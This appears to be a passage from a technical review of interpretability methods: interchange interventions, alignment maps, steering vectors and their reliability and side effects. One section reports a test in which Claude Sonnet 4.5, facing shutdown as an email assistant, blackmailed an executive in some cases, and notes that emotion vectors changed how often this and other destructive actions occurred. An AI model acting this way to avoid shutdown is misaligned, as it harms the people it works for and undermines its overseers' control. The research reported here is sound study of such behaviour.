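Addition produced the weakest results. In 17 + 25 = 42, the units digits produce a carry, so copying "no carry" from 30 + 47 should change the answer to 32. DAS averaged 31 per cent in Gemma-2-2b, and results in Llama showed only faint signs of success. Mueller and colleagues describe the Gemma result as chance and suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may encode it in a form that linear directions miss. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) reports a clearer failure. DAS swaps of the carry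 in four-digit addition gave the exact predicted answer on only 1.6 per cent of new problems in one version of a model and 12.5 per cent in another. These failures show that DAS training does not always find directions that work.

In most of the benchmark's tests, Mueller and colleagues drop any pair in which the model gets the base or source input wrong. This excludes the cases most likely to disprove a hypothesis. If they treated "is" as the correct verb for every singular subject in the eight-pattern network, this filter would remove "you", and accuracy would rise from 87.5 to 100 per cent. The scores from these tests therefore describe how models work when they answer correctly.

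Later methods have improved on some of these results. In *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report that adding a non-linear step to DAS raised the average for a city's country in Llama from 58 to 70 per cent. It did not help with the carry, where the average was 53 per cent. They warn that non-linear methods may find features that are not in the model, so the gains need further checks.

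Muratore and Mathis kept the map linear but removed the need to write out a small model in full. The researcher lists the possible answers and states how a swap should change them, and the training targets come from the network's own probabilities. At the best layer, their method matched or beat the published DAS results on all but two of the variables they list for multiple choice, science questions and addition. But when both methods had the same data and training, they performed about equally well, and DAS still did better on RAVEL.

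Their experiments also show that varied sources matter more than careful pairing. For the position of the correct option in Gemma, shuffling which source went with which base lowered accuracy by only 0.07 points, from 89.9 per cent. Accuracy fell to 84.2 per cent when they drew the sources from the 108 questions that served as bases. Drawing them from all 383 suitable questions raised it to 90.8 per cent, close to the 91.4 per cent achieved by carefully chosen pairs with known answers.

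## How flexible the map between activations and features may be

Interchange intervention accuracy depends on the alignment map as well as the network. DAS uses a rotation, but causal abstraction as usually defined allows any invertible function, and some features may need something more flexible than a rotation. However, if researchers can relabel activation patterns in any way, they can find that almost any feature controls the output.

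### A false explanation with perfect accuracy

In the two-number layer from the discussion of probing, the network outputs "are" if the first number is above zero and "is" otherwise. Someone could claim that the network uses the noun's first letter. On this account, it stores two variables, M and K. M is 1 if the noun begins with "m" and 0 if not. K is 1 for plural nouns that begin with "m" and singular nouns that don't, and 0 for all others. The network then outputs "are" if M and K are equal.

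This roundabout algorithm gives the right verb for every subject. It also passes every swap if we relabel the patterns as shown in the table.

| Subject | Activation pattern | M | K | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the men | (3, 1) | 1 | 1 | are |
| the balloons | (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | are |
| the lamp | (−1, −1) | 0 | 1 | is |
| the man | (−3, −1) | 1 | 0 | is |

Copying M from "the man" into "the balloons" gives M = 1 and K = 0. Those are the labels for "the man", so the map turns them back into (−3, −1), and the network outputs "is", as the algorithm predicts. All the other swaps also succeed, so interchange intervention accuracy is 100 per cent, even though the network's computation does not use the first letter.

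The algorithm predicts that copying M from "the men" into "the balloons" will change "are" to "is", but no rotation could produce this change. The two patterns differ only in their first number, which is 3 for "the men" and 1 for "the balloons", so copying the value along any direction raises that number or leaves it at 1, and the verb stays "are".

Low mutual information would also be a warning sign. If the four subjects are equally common as bases, setting M to 1 produces "are" half the time, and so does setting it to 0. So M carries 0 bits about the verb on average, compared with 1 bit for grammatical number, even though both features score 100 per cent on accuracy.

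### Why any algorithm fits any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that a relabelling of this kind almost always exists. Take any algorithm that solves a task and any network that solves it too. Under five assumptions, some alignment map makes every swap between real inputs succeed:

1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of text, because every text is a finite string of tokens.
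2. Different inputs always produce different activation patterns, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some pattern that leads to it.
4. The network has room for all the algorithm's variables, in the right order, with at least one number to spare in each layer.
5. The network answers every input correctly.

Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second assumption with probability 1 if it computes with unlimited precision. The third assumption can fail when a model has a large vocabulary, though they cite evidence that this is rare in practice.

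The proof builds the map one layer at a time:

1. Relabel the patterns so that every number in the new label differs from input to input. Any one of these numbers then identifies the whole input, so the value of any variable in the algorithm can be read from it.
2. Find the combinations that swaps would create. A label that mixes numbers from different inputs usually matches no ordinary pattern, so the map can send it to any pattern not yet in use.
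3. For each such combination, work out the algorithm's answer, and choose an unused pattern from which the network gives that answer.

With exact real numbers, the third step never runs out of patterns, because if one pattern clearly leads to "are", so do the infinitely many patterns close enough to it. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the number of patterns is finite, but a vector of 512 16-bit numbers still has up to 2⁸¹⁹² possible values.

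The map in this proof is like a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers, and the network supplies only a pattern for each answer. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers learn nothing from causal abstraction unless they also assume something about how networks encode features. Success is guaranteed if researchers allow all maps, so it isn't evidence about the network, but if they allow only linear maps, they may miss features that the network encodes in other ways.

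Philosophers debated a similar problem decades ago. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that it is trivial to claim a system performs a given computation if its physical states can be matched to computational states in any way at all. David Chalmers replied that the system's parts and the causal relations between them must also match the computation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) regard the new theorem as a stronger form of the old argument, because its maps meet causal requirements like those Chalmers described.

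### Perfect scores without the ability

Sutter and colleagues also trained flexible maps, because a proof that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it. They used reversible networks, neural networks whose every step can be undone exactly. They first returned to the equality task, with its two pairs of objects.

Accuracy for the algorithms that compare the objects in each pair again fell substantially by the third layer when the map was a rotation, but it was close to perfect at every layer when the map was a ten-layer reversible network. The finding that the comparisons are easiest to locate early in the network therefore depends on using rotations, and a researcher who used only the flexible map would have missed it.

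They then tried networks with random weights. The most complex map scored over 80 per cent at the first layer in the best of five attempts. The test swaps had not been used in training, so memorisation alone cannot explain the score. A random layer scrambles its inputs but has not been trained to compare them, so the map itself probably did much of the comparison.

The results for language models were more extreme. The task was indirect object identification, the two-name task from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should answer "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Changing it should make the model answer "Kristi".

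Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task during training, but all four reached 100 per cent accuracy on the swaps with random weights. After full training, the two smallest models scored lower than they had with random weights, perhaps because their activation patterns had come to point in similar directions, making them harder to separate with a map.

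These results go beyond the theorem, which applies only to networks that solve the task. They also cannot hold for every swap. If the base and the source are the same sentence, the swap changes nothing, and the model gives its ordinary answer, which will often be wrong in an untrained model. Random pairs of sentences would rarely include this case. Researchers who report accuracy on swaps should therefore also report the unaltered network's accuracy.

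The map needed less flexibility as training progressed. An eight-layer map was nearly perfect throughout training, including at the start, although the 410M model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A four-layer map was also nearly perfect, except for a dip at step 1,000. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only later in training. The accuracy of rotations rose roughly along with the model's own, and came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

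This is some evidence that training produces an encoding of the feature that a rotation can find. Sutter and colleagues share this intuition but say they cannot justify it formally. They also note that rotations sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task, so even a rotation may learn part of the answer.

### Whether the maps generalise

One objection to the theorem is that a map built from a lookup table should fail on inputs outside the table. The proof doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that it works on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues accept this and describe the construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

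One of their own experiments supports the reply. In the equality task, they also tested the algorithm that stores the first object. By the theorem, a perfect map should exist for this algorithm too, but accuracy stayed at around 50 per cent for every kind of map. When the flexible map was trained on 1,000 swaps, it could memorise them and got over 99 per cent right. When it was trained on 1.28 million, it could not memorise them and got at most 55 per cent right, even on those training swaps.

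The patterns still contained information about the first object, since no two of the 1.28 million inputs produced the same pattern. But training had moved patterns with the same answer close together. Among inputs with the same answer, the distance between the closest pair of patterns fell from 0.085 at the input to 0.0003 at the third layer. For inputs with different answers, the closest pair was still 0.089 apart at that layer. Because same-answer patterns are so close, it is hard for a map to recover details that the answer does not depend on.

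Geiger, Harding and Icard cite the difficulty of learning these maps as a sign of how contrived they must be. This is true of the algorithm that stores the first object, but they overstate the case by suggesting that reversible networks could not learn the maps at all. Maps learned by reversible networks were nearly perfect for the comparison algorithms and also succeeded in random language models.

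In a stricter test of generalisation, the language-model maps had low accuracy on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. The maps had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than a general way to swap the two roles. Testing only new sentences with familiar names would not have revealed this.

Testing whether a map generalises cannot rule out every false explanation. The objects in the equality task were random vectors, so the test swaps used objects that were new to the map, yet the map still scored over 80 per cent in a random network. A flexible map can learn and apply a general rule, such as how to compare two vectors, that the network itself has not learned.

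### Whether linear maps are the answer

Restricting the map to linear functions rules out the lookup table. The restriction also has some independent support, because later layers can easily read a feature that lies along a direction. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that needs a non-linear map, but most of the research they list looked only for linear encodings, which weakens this evidence.

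Smaller networks do provide counterexamples. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks encoded each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's length. Two copies of the same symbol therefore lay along one line and differed only in scale, so no rotation can assign them to separate coordinates. A researcher who allowed only linear maps would wrongly conclude that such a network does not store the positions separately.

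Requiring the alignment map to be linear is also too vague a restriction. In the two-number layer, only h₁ affects the verb, and h₂ is an unused copy of grammatical number. A linear, invertible map could use h₂ and h₁ − 3h₂ as its coordinates. For "the balloons", these are 1 and −2. Copying h₂ from "the man" changes the first coordinate to −1, and converting back gives h₁ = −2 + 3 × (−1) = −5. The verb becomes "is", so the unused copy appears to control it. A rotation that kept h₂ as a coordinate would leave h₁ unchanged, and the swap would correctly have no effect.

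The invertible map succeeds by changing h₁ whenever the researcher changes h₂. This suggests another restriction, that the map should not perform the computation attributed to the network. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit for the equality task. One part computes the final answer directly from all four objects. Another part records whether the left pair matches, but nothing uses that record. A researcher can relabel the first part as "whether the record agrees with the answer", which is always the same as whether the right pair matches. The circuit then counts as comparing each pair separately and combining the results, and every intervention gives the predicted answer.

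Although many people would disagree, Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that the circuit implements the algorithm, because the relabelling lets a researcher control the output and set each variable without disturbing the others. But they think the algorithm is a poor explanation of the circuit. Besides explaining behaviour they have already observed, people usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, and an algorithm forced onto a system by an elaborate relabelling is a poor guide to either.

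They support this with experiments in which variables found by linear maps helped predict how a model would handle variants of a task. For example, a model that can judge whether a price lies between two amounts in dollars might be asked the same question in Turkish lira. If the internal variable takes the right value on the new input, the model is likely to answer correctly.

This standard is useful but looser than a ban on maps that compute. It does not determine in advance which maps to allow, and Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the answer to vary between kinds of system and task. The dispute closely resembles the one about how powerful a probe may be, which researchers never settled either.

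### Several explanations of one network

Even when the map is limited, more than one explanation may fit the network. Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed in 2025 that several algorithms can align with one network, and that one algorithm can align with several parts of it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, take this to mean that neither of the two usual strategies can identify a unique explanation. One starts from a proposed algorithm and looks for it in the network. The other starts from the components that matter, known as a circuit, and tries to work out what they do.

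Some of this non-uniqueness is harmless. In the equality task, the algorithm that compares both pairs and the one that compares only the left pair first both passed with rotations, and they are compatible because the second is a less detailed version of the first. But the explanations based on grammatical number and the letter "m" conflict, because they predict different results if a researcher changes the first letter but not the number.

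Joshi and colleagues argue that a claim should be no stronger than its experiments can support. They use Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, which rises from what occurs together, to what happens after an intervention, to what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Evidence at one level does not support claims at the next. If an intervention at some layer makes a model refuse more requests, this supports the claim that changing the layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. It does not show that the layer contains the only mechanism for refusal, or that the effect will hold for new prompts designed to get around it.

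The highest level is less of an obstacle in neural networks than in medicine, because researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt. Joshi and colleagues call a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot separate an equivalence class. They compare it to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, if every plural subject in an experiment is a person and every singular subject is an object, no swap between them can separate grammatical number from being a person.

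Sun and Toneva propose to work with such classes directly, asking whether two networks use the same algorithm rather than which algorithm each uses. They make altered copies of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact. They then check whether each network's activation patterns are closer to those of its own copy or the other network. The score is 0 if a network is always closer to its own copy, and 1 if this happens only half the time.

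The first test used transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four hand-written algorithms sorted the list and two counted its entries, and each had 100 different implementations. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm got high scores. Different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43 against each other, while sorting and counting algorithms averaged 0.01.

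Earlier research had found one circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 models and another in Pythia models. Average scores were 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, and 0.13 between them. The families also differ in design and training data, which could account for some of the gap.

The method does not require naming an algorithm, but it still makes an assumption about the map's linearity, because it measures how close two sets of patterns are by how well a linear function turns one into the other. For pretrained models, it also needs a circuit to specify which components it may change, and Méloux and colleagues' result applies to circuits too.

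### What a claim about specificity must state

A researcher who reports that a feature controls an output should state which class of maps the search allowed. "Linear" is not precise enough, as the unused copy of grammatical number shows. Reporting the accuracy for several classes is more informative, from single neurons through rotations to reversible networks of a stated size. If a rotation achieves 95 per cent and a ten-layer map 97, the extra flexibility adds little. If the figures are 55 and 97, either the network encodes the feature non-linearly or the map itself is computing the feature.

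The claim should also specify what was new about the held-out inputs. For grammatical number, new pairings of familiar sentences are a weak test. New nouns are a stronger test, and new sentence structures are stronger still, because a map that has stored particular nouns or positions will fail on them.

The third requirement is a baseline from a network with the same architecture but random weights, using the same class of maps and the same amount of data to train the map. In Sutter and colleagues' language models, this baseline was 100 per cent for the most flexible maps, so no score from a trained model could have been evidence that the model had learned the algorithm. A low baseline is more reassuring, but subtracting it from the trained network's score does not give the network's own contribution, which would be negative for the two smallest Pythia models because they scored below their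 random versions. A trained network that has failed to learn the task is therefore a useful second baseline, because its activations have the structure that training produces, but it lacks the ability that the algorithm is supposed to explain.

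## Steering: how finely and how cleanly a feature can be turned up

An interchange intervention can give a feature only the values it takes on other inputs. In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the activations and can vary the vector's length to see how the output changes as the feature gets gradually stronger. This control matters most for features that come in degrees, such as politeness. In Woodward's terms, steering tests whether the feature works more like a radio's tuning dial or its on/off switch.

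### Building a steering vector

Most researchers steer with a mean-difference vector. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, made such vectors for 12 concepts, including joy, lying and medicine, in four steps:

1. Generate 500 texts that express the concept and 500 that express its opposite or come from an empty prompt.
2. Run each text through the model and average its activation patterns over all tokens at one layer.
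3. Average the results for each set of texts and subtract one average from the other to get the vector v.
4. Give the model a new prompt and replace the pattern h with h + αv at every token.

The number α is the steering strength, and a negative α steers away from the concept. Some researchers measure strength in multiples of v and others relative to the typical length of an activation pattern, so the same number can refer to very different amounts of steering.

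The first step follows Chen and colleagues' 2025 method for persona vectors, which represent character traits. The method needs only a plain-language description of the trait, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. Developers can also use a persona vector to monitor a trait, or apply it with a negative strength to suppress a trait that further training has introduced by accident.

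### How the output responds to strength

Taimeskhanov and colleagues worked out what to expect in a simplified model whose word scores are a linear function of the activation pattern. If a word z has probability p(z) without steering, its probability with steering is proportional to

p(z) × e^(αM(z))

M(z) is the word's average log probability after texts with the concept, minus its average after texts without it. Suppose a model continues "The man in the park" with "is", "are" or "were", and a vector for plural subjects gives these words M values of 0, 2 and 3. The formula then gives these probabilities:

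| Strength α | "is" | "are" | "were" | Either plural verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.86 | 1.00 |

As steering gets stronger, the probability of a plural verb rises and then levels off, but the probability of "are" peaks and then falls as "were" overtakes it. Strong steering therefore changes the tense as well as the number. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that in their simplified model, the probabilities of most words rise and then fall, while those of the few words with the highest M keep rising.

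Using more steering strengths does not necessarily give more control. If all five strengths in the table are equally likely, they carry 0.49 bits about whether the verb is plural. Using only strengths 0 and 4 gives 0.76 bits, because a verb form has two values and the intermediate strengths mostly add uncertainty. If each of five strengths produced a recognisably different level of politeness, they would carry 2.3 bits. Measuring this information requires recording how much the outputs vary at each strength, since a curve of averages does not show whether neighbouring levels overlap.

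Taimeskhanov and colleagues then tested eleven real language models. At each steering strength, they sampled 32 responses to each of 12 prompts, and another model judged whether each response contained the concept. As strength increased, the share of responses containing the concept mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions where punctuation marks became the most likely next tokens and the text broke down.

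At very high strengths, αv is much longer than everything else in the residual stream. The normalisation step before the word scores then removes the length and leaves only the direction of v, so the concept is as strong as it can be and the model gives every prompt the same word probabilities. At a strength of 200, the most likely words included "happiness" and "laughter" for joy, and "clinical" and "patients" for medicine.

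Text can become incoherent well before that point. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares five steering strengths in Qwen3.5-27B on 313 prompts from a benchmark of harmful requests. The model's misalignment score was low under weak steering, which had little effect, and low again under strong steering, because many responses were repeated markers or almost empty. A researcher who looked only at the score might think strong steering had made the model safer.

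*Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) compares steering to prompting in models that simulate people. In the experiment on gratitude, the weakest steering had less effect than a text meant to evoke the emotion, and the strongest had more. But only 72 per cent of the responses at the strongest setting were in a usable format, so the result describes only those responses. In a second experiment, on feeling a lack of control, even the weakest steering had more effect than the text.

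Not all curves are S-shaped. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports three patterns for five traits:

- For autonomy and deference, the effect grew steadily until the output suddenly collapsed.
- For eagerness to use tools, medium strengths made performance worse, and high strengths produced a new, stable kind of behaviour.
- For persistence and risk calibration, more strength only stopped the model from asking the user questions, without leading it to do anything else instead.

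The paper also concludes that collapse depends on a push's direction as well as its length. One piece of evidence is that, at a strength of 3, the model tolerated the autonomy vector but not the deference vector. But the deference vector was 2.7 times as long, so the different results could be due to length rather than direction.

With curves like these, a single slope is a poor measure of how well a vector works. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) rejects a straight-line fit to its data and points out that comparing slopes gives results that depend on the steering strength and fails near a ceiling. Instead, it compares the strengths needed to produce the same effect. If a vector needs a strength of 2 in a chat and 4 when the model acts as an agent, it is half as potent in the second setting, even if both curves level off at the same height.

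### Inputs that move the opposite way

A smooth average curve can hide large differences between prompts. If steering raises a score by 2 for two thirds of the prompts and lowers it by 1 for the rest, the average score rises by 1.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each covering one behaviour and containing 500 test questions. For each question, they took the score of the answer that showed the behaviour, minus the score of the answer that didn't, and checked whether steering increased this difference. Steering reduced it for about a third of the questions overall, and for between 3 and 50 per cent of the questions in each set. A vector that raised or lowered the difference at random would reduce it for about 50 per cent of questions.

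*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) found that in many of the least reliable datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs. In some datasets, biases unrelated to the intended behaviour accounted for much of the variation in steering's effect. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that the mean-difference vector pushed the wrong way at most layers on three of four tasks. It attributes the vectors' fragility to a few directions to which the model's behaviour is extremely sensitive. These directions typically accounted for 1 to 5 per cent of a vector's squared length, and removing them made the vectors more robust.

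Braun and colleagues found that steering works better when the examples used to build the vector agree. For each question, they compared the vector with the difference between the activation patterns for the two answers. Steering had larger effects and shifted fewer questions in the wrong direction when these differences pointed in similar directions. If they were scattered, their average suited few of the questions. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, behaviours that are easier to steer also need fewer examples to produce a stable vector.

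Steering also worked better when the two groups of patterns were further apart relative to the spread within each group. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no useful relationship between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours, but it measured the distance between the groups without dividing by their spread. Both results may be right, since two groups can be far apart on average and still overlap.

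If a push has opposite effects on different prompts, conditional irrelevance fails, because the output also depends on what else the activation pattern contains.

### Side effects

A steering vector gives one-to-one control only if it changes the intended feature and little else. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested both in *AxBench*, using 500 concepts in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For each concept, they steered the model's responses to ten ordinary instructions at 14 strengths. A language model rated each response 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how well it related to the instruction, and its fluency. They used half the instructions to choose the best strength and the other half to score it.

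The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. Wu and colleagues separately tested how well most of the methods detected each concept in text. The table gives averages over two layers in each model.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt asking for the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
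| LoRA, a form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder unit | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The mean difference and the probe were equally good at detection, but the mean difference steered better. Choosing autoencoder units by how well they detected the concept raised their detection score to 0.917 but lowered their steering score slightly, to 0.157. These results add to the evidence that a direction that detects a feature well may still be poor for steering it.

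A low steering score can mean that the concept never appeared or that steering ruined the response. Wu and colleagues found that, for every method, responses became less relevant to the instruction as steering strength increased. The concept became more prominent and then less so when they steered earlier layers, but mostly kept growing more prominent when they steered later ones.

The autoencoders may have done badly partly because the concepts came from automatic labels for their units, and those labels were often shallow or inaccurate. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, used labelled data to select the units and write better descriptions of them. They report that autoencoders then came close to LoRA's performance on the same benchmark.

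Another common measure of side effects is cross-entropy, the model's average error in predicting text. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that it rose as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction, then eventually levelled off, and they conclude that steering always harms general performance. But cross-entropy can rise without any side effects. A vector that only changed "is" to "are" would increase it, because most texts have some singular subjects. It is better to measure the error on text where the feature should make no difference, similar to Hao and Linzen's check on words without grammatical number.

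The steering method also matters. In the Qwen3.6-27B experiments in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), uniform steering raised prediction error more at higher strengths, and the text became less coherent. Two methods that shifted the activations in a more controlled way did not show the same rise in error.

Steering one trait can change others too. The paper on the 35-billion-parameter model concludes that its steering vectors for five traits mainly act on a single trait, agency. On a benchmark that scores each trait separately, this could count as five successes.

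Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, built vectors for 171 emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion, they averaged activations over 1,200 short stories and subtracted the average across emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text. In one test, the model played an email assistant that was about to be shut down and had compromising information about an executive. It blackmailed the executive in 22 per cent of cases, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Steering with the despair vector raised this rate, and steering with the calm vector lowered it.

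The effect of steering with a positive emotion may depend on the model and the behaviour. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Mythos Preview, reports that vectors for positive emotions made destructive actions more common and those for negative emotions made them less common. A developer who chose a vector by its label could easily shift the behaviour in the wrong direction.

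### Comparing a vector with random vectors, other features and prompts

Any large enough push to a model's activations changes its output, so researchers need to show that the effect depends on the push's direction. The simplest control is a random vector of equal length. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) uses this control, matching the lengths at every token position. *Angular Steering* (2025) rotates activations in a plane to change how readily models refuse requests. It also tested planes made from two random directions, which had little or no effect in five of six models.

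A random vector may disrupt the rest of the output without changing the target behaviour, as Venkatesh and Kurapath's did. Researchers should therefore test the random vector on every measure they use for the steering vector.

Random directions are also an easy comparison because they carry little information about any feature. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, used a harder one in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word in the vocabulary, they calculated a J-lens vector, a direction that gives the average effect of small changes in the activations on the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later. They then split ordinary mean-difference vectors for concepts into a part built from a few J-lens vectors and a remainder.

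In the first experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. The researchers replaced the chosen item's vector with another item's and counted a success if the new item became one of the five most likely words. They scaled the two parts to the same size. The second experiment used questions with an unstated middle step, such as "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" Replacing the vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6.

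| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Questions with a middle step |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-lens part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens values held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the concept vector's variance in the first experiment and about 10 to 15 per cent in the second. Most of a mean-difference vector may therefore contribute little to a given output, even when the whole vector steers that output well. Most of the remainder's effect also passed through the J-lens directions (last row).

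Gurnee and colleagues also compared removing directions with control changes of the same size. Removing the ten most active J-lens directions at each token made the model describe its stream of consciousness in much more detached language, while the control changes left the descriptions close to normal.

Vectors for other features can also serve as controls, because they come from the same procedure and carry real information. Sofroniew and colleagues used 35 emotion vectors to test how the model chose between activities. They split 64 activities into two groups of 32 and steered only on the words describing activities in the first group. The model then chose between every pair of activities, and they gave each activity an Elo score, a rating based on wins and losses.

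The vector for "blissful" raised the steered activities' scores by an average of 212 points, and the vector for "hostile" lowered them by an average of 303. On the standard Elo scale, these changes would move an activity's chance of beating an equally rated rival from 50 per cent to about 77 and 15 per cent respectively. All the vectors had the same strength, half the average length of an activation pattern, so strength does not explain their different effects.

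Prompting is the right baseline for practical control. In *AxBench*, asking the model for the concept worked better than any steering method. The experiment on gratitude shows that researchers can also use prompts to gauge how large an effect ordinary text can have. If a vector produces a larger effect than any prompt does, they have less reason to think that the same change happens in ordinary use.

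### From producing a behaviour to using a feature

If adding a politeness vector makes a model's answers more polite, the direction can cause polite answers, but the model may not use that direction when it is polite without steering. For example, the Pythia unit promoted plural verbs when switched on but normally tracked the nearer noun.

A model can also use a feature for some tasks and not for others. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and replaced the J-lens vector for each passage's language with that of another language. When they replaced Spanish with French, the model identified a Spanish passage as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But when continuing the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was about equally detectable in the activations whether the model was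 answering questions or continuing the passage. An experimenter who tested only the questions might have concluded that this direction determines which language the model writes in.

Measurements from unsteered runs can help show whether a steering effect reflects how the model normally works. Sofroniew and colleagues measured the emotion vectors before steering and found that activation along the "blissful" vector correlated with the model's preferences (r = 0.71). Across the 35 emotions, each vector's correlation with preference also predicted how much steering with it changed the preferences (r = 0.85). This pattern would be unlikely if the vectors affected preferences only under steering. It doesn't establish how much the unsteered preferences depend on these vectors, because an appealing activity could activate "blissful" and also be chosen for other reasons.

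Reducing a feature where the behaviour already occurs is more informative. The calm vector lowered the blackmail rate from 22 per cent without steering, so it affected something the model did on its own. Removing the despair direction would test more directly whether despair contributes to blackmail, since calm could reduce blackmail without acting on despair.

The push should also be no stronger than the variation real inputs produce. In another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments, replacing one country, month, animal or number with another gave the expected answer in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength raised this to 101. The 25 extra successes are weaker evidence about normal processing, because a strong push can activate pathways that ordinary inputs don't.

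The most direct test of whether a behaviour depends on a feature is to hold the feature fixed while changing an input that normally affects the behaviour. For politeness, a researcher could give the model a formal request but hold its activation along the politeness direction at the value it had for a casual request. If the answer becomes casual, the effect of the formal wording passes through that direction. If it stays polite, the model can produce politeness in some other way, even if the vector steers it well.

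## Interventions that create states the network never enters

A large change to activations can move them outside the range that ordinary inputs produce. Replacing a value from a base input with one from a source input can also create an unnatural state, even though each value is natural, because there may be no input that produces the source value together with the rest of the base activations. The network still gives an output, but that output may show only how the network handles a state it never enters in ordinary use.

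### Combining two natural patterns

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a circle. Suppose a layer holds two numbers, and the patterns that realise some feature value fill a disc of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the disc. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is 1.41 from the centre.

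Swapping a single coordinate between two random points in the disc produces a point outside it only about 9 per cent of the time. But if the natural patterns form a circle with nothing inside, as those for the days of the week do in GPT-2 Small, almost every such swap produces a point off the circle.

Grant and colleagues prove that swaps are always safe only when each value of one coordinate can occur with every combination of the others. This condition often fails in language. "Scissors" is nearly always plural, so copying a singular value into the pattern for "the scissors" creates a combination that rarely occurs in ordinary English.

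Grant and colleagues studied how common such states are by testing three methods on language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They added a mean-difference vector, replaced patterns with an autoencoder's reconstructions, and swapped features using a version of DAS that learns how many dimensions to copy. The researchers compared the altered patterns with the natural patterns they were meant to imitate, using the earth mover's distance, which is the least average movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. The baseline was the distance between groups of natural patterns.

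All three methods exceeded the baseline, even though such interventions often change the output as intended. Autoencoders were almost certain to exceed it because they only approximate the original patterns. Grant and colleagues present the result as evidence that departures from natural states are common, not that the methods' conclusions are wrong.

### A network with four inputs

A small network shows how a successful intervention can mislead. Its input is a pattern of four numbers, h₁ to h₄, and it has three units:

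unit 1 = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
unit 2 = h₂ − 0.5
unit 3 = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

A unit with a negative total outputs 0. The network adds the three outputs to get a score. A pattern belongs to class A if its score is above 0 and to class B otherwise. Each class has two natural realisers.

The mean-difference vector from class B to class A is:

(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) − (0, 0, 1, 0.5) = (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5)

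The table shows what happens when a researcher adds this vector to each B pattern.

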